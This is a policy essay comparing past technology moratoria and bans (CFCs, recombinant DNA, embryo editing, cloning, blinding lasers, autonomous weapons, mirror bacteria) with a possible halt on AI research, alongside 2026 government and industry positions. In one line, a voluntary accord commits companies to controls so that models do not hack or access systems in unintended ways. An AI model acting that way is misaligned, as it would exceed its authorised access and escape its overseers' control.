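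DuPont later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily on the scientific consensus, more than two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe think it had effectively made the decision in 1986, partly to create a more profitable business. Smith (1998) similarly finds that DuPont put its shareholders first throughout the controversy. CFCs became less profitable between 1975 and 1986 while the evidence against them grew stronger, so one cannot tell from this case which change mattered more.

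The treaty also made it expensive for a country to stay out. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and they later extended the ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could keep making CFCs but would lose most of its foreign customers. By 1993, when the Ozone Secretariat published its *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, members had also agreed to stop selling CFCs to non-members.

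Poorer countries objected that industrialised ones consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs and had therefore caused the problem. Poorer countries' use was growing quickly, so the treaty would have failed without them. The 1987 agreement gave them ten extra years to comply. But its Article 10 offered only technical assistance, according to UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). In London in June 1990, the members replaced that article with one creating a fund to pay these countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. They set its budget at $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

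Governments at the London meeting also agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. Richer states refused to make companies license their new technology, so the large producers kept most of their commercial advantage. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the extra profits from the remaining CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, which also damaged the ozone layer, though less. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning, instead of waiting for a new chemical. A company that supports a ban to sell the replacement therefore takes a considerable risk.

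The treaty has eliminated about 99 percent of the substances it controls, but the incentive to cheat remained. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had used the gas because it was cheap. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities intervened.

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* restricted a product and encouraged research, which is its most important limitation as a precedent for restricting research. In the preamble they adopted in 1990, governments stressed the importance of cooperating to research and develop alternative technologies. Chemists could respond to the ban by inventing substitutes, but a halt on AI research would forbid many of the inventions that AI companies would otherwise turn to.

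Maxwell and Briscoe also warn against expecting the same conditions elsewhere. The costs of replacing CFCs were spread across many users, and the producers expected to profit. Maxwell and Briscoe thought climate policy would concentrate costs on a few parties and spread the benefits widely. An AI halt would distribute costs and benefits in a similar way.

### Berg's argument about public funding

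Paul Berg, who had led the call for the recombinant DNA moratorium, argued in *Nature* in 2008 that it worked partly because most of the scientists were employed by public institutions, so they could meet and speak openly. He thought economic self-interest had since complicated many questions in science. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports Berg's argument and contrasts those scientists with AI companies, which often keep their methods secret.

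The history supports Berg only in part, because commercial interest in recombinant DNA began early. Scientists from companies including Merck, General Electric and Searle attended the Asilomar meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes safety concerns and commercial hopes as already in tension when biologists first copied animal genes in bacteria. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the call for the moratorium, co-founded Genentech in 1976.

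But these were still hopes in 1974. No company had a recombinant drug to sell or investors waiting for one, and a seven-month halt did very little harm to a patent applicant. Berg's argument is more convincing if it is about how much scientists already depended on commercial income, since some plainly expected to earn it later.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws a more encouraging lesson from Berg's article, citing the absence of reported accidents since Asilomar as evidence that careful controls need not stop progress. That record is a good argument for safety rules but much weaker evidence about a halt, because nearly all of the work took place after the moratorium ended.

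### Heritable genome editing

Biologists can now edit the DNA of a human embryo, and the resulting person would pass the changes on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate, but they supported laboratory research. At the time hardly anyone was trying to make money from edited babies, so few people stood to lose money because of the statement.

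That same month the US Congress forbade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The rule is part of an annual spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing it. In Europe, Article 13 of the Oviedo convention also prohibits changes to the DNA of a person's descendants.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists widely condemned the experiment because nobody knew whether the editing had caused other, harmful mutations. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

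In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on such births, lasting perhaps five years. Each country would then be able to allow particular uses after giving notice and consulting others. Governments did not adopt the proposal as a treaty.

In May 2025 two professional societies for gene and cell therapy joined the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, in calling for a ten-year moratorium. The alliance's members include companies that develop gene therapies for people already born. These companies probably had a commercial reason to support the moratorium as well as an ethical one, since a scandal over edited babies could discourage patients and regulators from accepting their products.

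By then other investors wanted to go ahead. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American start-ups that reportedly considered embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked in the field for six years, told Undark that before 2025 he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it toward the clinic. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and one of its founders, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

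Tie showed reporters her New York laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (29 September 2026). Origin tests its editing tools on cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Tie hopes to collect enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the restriction on the FDA. R. Alta Charo, a legal scholar, told NPR she feared "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reported in October that Tie had also called for public funding and a regulatory route to clinical use.

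The market for editing embryos to prevent disease may be small because a substitute already exists. Most couples at risk can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose one without the harmful gene. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told TecnoAndroid that editing would help only a very small fraction of people. About 96,000 births in the United States involved IVF in 2023. If clinics charged $5,000, which Origo gives as a possible cost, to edit the embryo for each of those births, they would take in $480 million a year. Companies that wanted a larger market would have to attract people who could conceive without IVF, perhaps by offering traits such as greater height. Some critics suspect that this is the real aim, but Tie denies it.

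Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since He Jiankui's experiment, so the restrictions appear to have held. But a few tens of millions of dollars have been enough to create companies whose future depends on changing the law. A rule is easier to adopt before there is much money in a technology, but it may be hardest to maintain years later.

### The size of the AI business

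AI is already far past that early stage. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77 percent more than in 2025. The *Financial Times* calculated the total, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of the money is for data centres and the chips inside them, though the companies also use some of that capacity for work other than AI. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans further in July.

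Revenue figures are less certain. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, though another report weeks earlier had put it at just over $40 billion. Annualised revenue is normally a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it overstates what a growing company earned over the past year. If monthly revenue had doubled steadily over a year, the year's total would be about three quarters of the annualised figure.

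These amounts can be compared with the CFC market as shares of world output, which was roughly $17 trillion in 1987 and is about $120 trillion in 2026:

| Measure | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Annual CFC sales, late 1980s | $1 billion | 0.006% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, mid-2026 | $135 billion | 0.11% |
| Planned capital spending of the four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 0.6% |

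As a share of the world economy, the revenue of two AI companies is nearly 20 times as large as the CFC market was, and the planned investment is about 100 times as large. A single country can depend on AI even more. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. These figures overstate AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment is imported. Even so, they help explain why a government might hesitate to interrupt the spending.

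Individual AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont could have survived without CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no business other than AI.

Large totals can mislead, however. The $8 billion figure DuPont gave in 1975 equaled about half a percent of American output, and most of it came from businesses that used CFCs rather than made them. Nearly all of those businesses survived the phase-out because customers still wanted products such as refrigerators. The cost of an AI halt would similarly depend on how much of the present AI business could continue without new research.

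### Whether the stakes rule out a halt

A halt on new training could leave the revenue from existing models intact, which is one reply to people who conclude from such figures that no government would ever agree to stop AI research. Customers would keep paying for models that already write software or answer questions, and data centres would keep running them. AI companies would also save money. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users.

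Current revenue would not protect investors, though, because they have paid for growth. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 20 times its reported annualised revenue. A standard formula values a company at next year's profit divided by the difference between investors' required return and the expected growth rate. If investors require a 10 percent return, a company that will make a $10 billion profit next year is worth $200 billion if it is expected to grow 5 percent a year, but only $100 billion if it is not expected to grow. Wider use of existing models would allow some growth during a halt, but probably much less than investors expect.

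Competition would also reduce profits. Once the leaders could no longer improve their models, rivals could catch up and push prices down. Customers would benefit, but companies that had borrowed to build data centres might be unable to repay their loans. Chip makers would lose orders for chips to train models, although demand for chips to run them could continue.

The other reply is that some leading companies have asked for a common slowdown, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in September 2026. DuPont's history suggests taking such requests seriously, because a company that refused to stop alone may accept a limit that also binds its competitors. It also suggests checking the terms, because DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly to avoid faster regulation at home and wanted a transition lasting 20 or 30 years. An AI company could favour a slowdown that preserved its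 lead and oppose a halt that ended its growth. Companies that are behind have less reason to agree to either.

These replies show that commercial stakes do not make a halt impossible, especially one that lets people keep using existing models. But AI still lacks anything like the $9 change to a refrigerator. Permitted systems built for particular tasks could meet a hospital's need to read scans or a drug company's need to design molecules. They could not replace the general-purpose system, able to do almost any job, that many investors are paying for, and nobody yet has a version of that system known to be safe.

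## Agreement that the work is dangerous

A government is more likely to accept the losses from a halt if it believes the research is dangerous. Advocates of restrictions therefore try to build a consensus, which can mean agreement among experts that a technology is dangerous, agreement among states on a rule about it, or a procedure, used in many international bodies, that allows a text to pass only if no state objects.

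Agreement among scientists, agreement among governments and a formal international decision can each exist without the others. Many leading biologists have warned against creating mirror bacteria, but no treaty forbids it. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. In November 2026 the parties to a weapons convention adopted a plan on autonomous weapons without objection, although they disagreed about whether any new rule should bind them. The UN General Assembly passed its declaration on human cloning by majority vote, with 34 states opposed.

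### Human cloning at the United Nations

Scientists can create a cloned embryo by transferring the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. In reproductive cloning, they place the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, they grow it for only a few days and then extract stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue.

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts. By 2001 several groups claimed that they would soon clone a person, and France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a treaty against human reproductive cloning. Nearly every government opposed the practice. India's delegate, for example, doubted its safety, chances of success, usefulness and ethics.

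Countries disagreed about cloning for research. Costa Rica, the United States and many others wanted to ban it along with reproductive cloning. They regarded an embryo as a human life and objected to creating one in order to destroy it. They also argued that once laboratories had cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. Belgium, Britain and others wanted to ban reproductive cloning immediately and let each country decide about research.

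Each side preferred having no treaty to accepting the other's. Supporters of a total ban thought a narrower one would imply that research cloning was acceptable. Their opponents could already ban reproductive cloning in their own countries, so they had little reason to give up research for a treaty. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later it settled for a declaration.

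The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 with votes from fewer than half of the 191 member states. 84 voted in favour, 34 voted against, 37 abstained and 36 were absent. The Assembly asked governments to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Several delegates took this as a call for a total ban, but South Africa's delegate thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue their research.

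The United Nations record of the vote shows that the opponents included Britain, China, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, all of which had strong stem-cell research. Several said the declaration would not change their policies. Norwegian law banned both kinds of cloning, but Norway also voted against the declaration because the text did not have every state's support.

National laws did most of what the treaty would have done. In 2001 Britain made implanting a cloned embryo a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but continued to license research. Japan had passed a similar ban on implantation a year earlier, and dozens of other countries also prohibit reproductive cloning. A protocol to Europe's Oviedo convention has banned cloning human beings since 2001 in the states that have joined it. The United States, which had campaigned for a worldwide ban on both reproductive and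 research cloning, never passed a federal law against either. The House of Representatives twice approved a total ban, but the Senate, like the United Nations, was divided over research.

Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. The laws are probably only part of the reason, because cloning remains unreliable in animals and few people want to clone themselves. Still, the case shows that a technology can be restricted even when a treaty fails. If most countries already want to forbid something and gain little by allowing it, they can ban it separately.

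### Blinding lasers

Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, states negotiate separate protocols on particular weapons. In October 1995 they agreed on one against lasers designed to blind people permanently. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's account of the negotiations by a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban.

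When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of specialists in lasers, eye injuries, psychology and law. The specialists had to consider the argument that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited these weapons, but the vast majority favoured a specific rule.

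Governments paid more attention to blinding lasers in 1995, when the weapons were about to go on sale. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, exhibited a portable laser at an arms fair and advertised in a leaflet that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. The laser's official purpose was to disrupt optical equipment.

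The United States was the only country to oppose a protocol outright at a preparatory meeting in January 1995. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and support negotiations against them. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy.

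The United States, Britain and France still wanted to protect other military lasers. Armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and either kind could blind someone by accident. The negotiators therefore banned only lasers designed to blind, even if blinding was just one of their purposes. States had to take precautions with other lasers, but accidental blinding did not break the rule. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require inspections, so the protocol covers only use and transfer.

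Blinding lasers had little military value because an army could give them up and keep its other lasers and its ordinary weapons. They were also not yet in wide use. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, described them as on the verge of large-scale production before the protocol. Some may already have been used, however. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s, and Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported the ICRC's claim that a flash from an Iraqi bunker had blinded an American soldier in 1991.

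Scharre and Lamberth think the ban has worked remarkably well, and attribute this partly to its clarity. The protocol's text is less clear than the idea behind it. It allows incidental blinding from lasers used against optical equipment, but a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them and leaves the binoculars unharmed. Doswald-Beck thought this exception could not justify deliberately blinding someone. Governments initially went further than the wording required. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser during the conference, and Norinco apparently withdrew its weapon from sale.

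The same conference failed to agree on stricter rules for landmines, which had been its main purpose. The delegates and the consensus procedure were the same, but armies already had millions of landmines and considered them useful.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The parties to the CCW began discussing these weapons in 2014. At their 2021 review conference, they agreed to continue talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

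The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but only by leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The conference had to decide what to do with them. Press reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* and a Romanian summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage by Antena 3, give these positions:

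| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control |
| ICRC and campaign groups | Adopt a binding treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others |
| China and Iran | Open to a new protocol, or in favour of one |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey | Prefer an agreement without legal force |
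| United States | Reluctant to accept a binding treaty |
| Russia | Opposed to a mandate to negotiate |

Some of these positions were less fixed than the table suggests. Antena 3 also reports that European states generally expressed support for a protocol or openness to one. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a French attempt to combine binding and non-binding provisions. It also reports that Washington wanted any negotiations to last five years. Campaigners explained in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that they wanted one year.

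Russia delayed the talks from the first day with procedural objections. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. He works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. The majority first offered to replace a binding protocol with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

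In the final text, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that, the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations.

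By that count, more than four fifths of UN members wanted negotiations, enough to start them if the conference had decided by vote. They could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where a military power could not veto it, but the treaty would not bind a power that refused to join. States did this in 2008 for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, after talks in the CCW had made little progress. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

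The consensus procedure alone cannot explain the failure, because the laser ban passed under it. In 1995 domestic pressure changed the policy of the one government that openly opposed a ban. In 2026 several major military powers were reluctant, and they expected autonomous weapons to be very useful. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently are already used in some conflicts. A ban on autonomous weapons could also affect drones, missiles and many other systems, because "autonomous" describes how a weapon operates, whereas blinding lasers were a small class of devices.

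### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because every important molecule would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

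In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria could be a major danger. Two signatories later wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They expected that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

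Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and immune defences normally clear them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed their host. Outside the body, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

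One reason to doubt the danger is that mirror bacteria could not digest many natural nutrients. Adamala and colleagues reply that some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and that engineers could enable mirror bacteria to use ordinary sugar. As a safeguard, scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a chemical not found in nature. But evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and other scientists could deliberately remove it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people but could not protect whole ecosystems.

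The evidence for these dangers is indirect. Biologists resolved many of their fears about recombinant DNA by testing it in sealed laboratories, but a full test of mirror bacteria would require creating one. They can test parts of the argument more safely, and experiments already show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. Adamala and colleagues suggest more studies of this kind and invite contrary evidence.

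Scientists concerned about mirror bacteria recommend prohibiting research intended to create them and asking funders not to support it. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They would place no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The recommendations would therefore have little effect on most scientists' work.

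Several signatories helped plan meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. That year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. The committee advises governments, but neither it nor the scientists can bind states.

Some scientists disagree about how much to restrict. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism was still a remote prospect and that fear of one should not stop research on the molecules. Adamala and colleagues would also allow most of that research, so the hardest disagreement is about the steps between making the molecules and making an organism. For example, a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes proteins in cells, could make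 mirror drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

So far scientists have given up the goal of building mirror bacteria, which was distant and had few foreseeable benefits. The agreement will be harder to keep if a valuable drug depends on a step that also makes the bacteria much easier to build.

### Whether agreement needs a disaster

A visible disaster can help persuade governments to restrict a dangerous technology, and some people think they won't act without one, but it isn't always enough. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped persuade governments to adopt the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Baruch Plan failed even though the world had seen what nuclear weapons could do at Hiroshima. A disaster can even make a technology more attractive to governments by proving how powerful it is.

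The ban on blinding laser weapons is the best evidence that states can act without a disaster happening first. To help governments picture the harm, the ICRC put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its brochure. The Chinese and American laser weapons then showed that the danger was close. Countries also outlawed reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a person, and biologists turned against mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could build them.

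In each of these counterexamples, the people who accepted the restriction gave up little, so the cases do not show that a warning alone would persuade governments to give up a technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A disaster would not guarantee agreement either, since people might blame a particular company or a careless operator rather than the technology. Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan if the first one could be irreversible, as Adamala and colleagues fear with mirror bacteria and some researchers fear with superintelligence.

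Waiting can also make a restriction harder to adopt. Blinding lasers were close enough to production in 1995 for governments to take them seriously, but no army relied on them yet. By 2026 governments had plenty of evidence that autonomous weapons were real, and their armed forces had invested heavily in them.

### How broad a ban can be

A ban attracts the most support when it covers only what nearly everyone opposes. The cloning treaty failed because its strongest supporters insisted on including research that other countries valued. The laser protocol succeeded after its supporters agreed not to restrict other military lasers. The warning about mirror bacteria similarly exempts most work on mirror molecules.

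A narrow proposal can still fail if powerful states want what it forbids. In Geneva, the majority compromised mostly on how binding the rules would be rather than on which weapons they would cover, so the talks did not fully test a narrower ban. But Russia's reported objection to any mention of prohibitions suggests that a shorter list of forbidden weapons would not have secured agreement.

Narrow bans are also harder to enforce early. Advocates of a total cloning ban had a reasonable practical argument, because a cloned embryo in a laboratory is only one step from a pregnancy. Adamala and colleagues address the same problem by proposing to restrict a few earlier steps that have little other use, such as making a complete mirror genome. The ban would stay narrow, but several difficult steps would remain between permitted work and a living organism.

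For AI, a ban on superintelligence alone could appeal to people who disagree about whether today's models are dangerous. But to prevent superintelligence, states would probably have to restrict large training runs and some research on better methods, and companies want both for many other purposes. Creating mirror life requires a mirror genome, which hardly anyone needs for anything else, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Negotiators could begin with a narrow ban and add earlier steps later, as states can do for weapons through the CCW's separate protocols. The cloning talks suggest that some states would refuse, because they thought the first ban too weak or feared what it would later include.

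## Where governments, companies and the public stand on halting AI

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China is asking for a halt to AI research. Several heads of AI companies want to slow it. Under their proposal, which they call pacing, training continues but new capabilities have to wait for safety work.

### The United States

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within days of company leaders calling for one in September. He told reporters at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, NPR). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to competition with China and adds that his allies consider the warnings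 overblown or self-serving.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls on its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
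- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the others

The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. These controls affect research because they apply during training, but they don't limit the size of the models a company can train, and ignoring them would break no law.

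Official American terminology can make these agreements sound narrower than they are. On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An American statement about superintelligence, or SI, may therefore concern any AI system, not only one far beyond human ability.

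Some members of Congress want much more. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027. Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, so for now Ansari's statement mainly shows that the idea of halting AI has reached national politics.

### China and the AI dialogue

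Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold talks on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the account each government published afterward. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two accounts are otherwise nearly the same. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

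Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the American aims in a speech before the next meeting. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the US and China to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. The incident channel would let either country promptly warn the other. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences on AI.

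Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi proposed working together to prevent security risks and to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it rests on Bessent's account. It covers more decisions than the agreement Xi and President Biden reached in 2024, which was that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

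At a news conference back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) found few tangible plans from the summit. At the same news conference, he threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, because he thought China would take the centres.

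Nothing the two governments have announced would stop or slow research. An incident channel could still help a later agreement, because each side would learn how the other responds to bad news about its own laboratories.

Chinese state media were hostile to the slowdown that American executives proposed. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A newspaper's opinion is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than a State Council text. But the complaint has some basis, because the most prominent American proposal combines talks with continued limits on advanced chip sales to China. A slowdown on those terms could preserve the American lead, and in the compliance model China would gain less from mutual restraint.

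### The European Union and the United Nations

The European Union has the most extensive binding law of the four, the AI Act of 2024, but it largely exempts research. Article 2 excludes models made solely for scientific research and, generally, research and testing before a product reaches the market. It also excludes military uses. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Their makers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report incidents. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe may have to change how it trains the model, but the law sets no upper limit on what anyone may build.

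The United Nations has so far set up bodies to study and discuss AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a panel of 40 scientists to report on the technology. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel's reports may not prescribe policy. The Assembly can recommend a halt but cannot order one. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN talks on autonomous weapons do not cover AI research in general.

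### What companies and researchers ask for

Calls to stop came before the calls for pacing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories carried on, and no government imposed one. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

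Anthropic's Dario Amodei took a more moderate position in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which links to a July 2026 open letter whose title states the same theme. He proposes that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He writes that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

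The leaders of rival companies replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow, suggesting that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would restrict only products, so a company could go on using an unreleased model to develop a stronger one.

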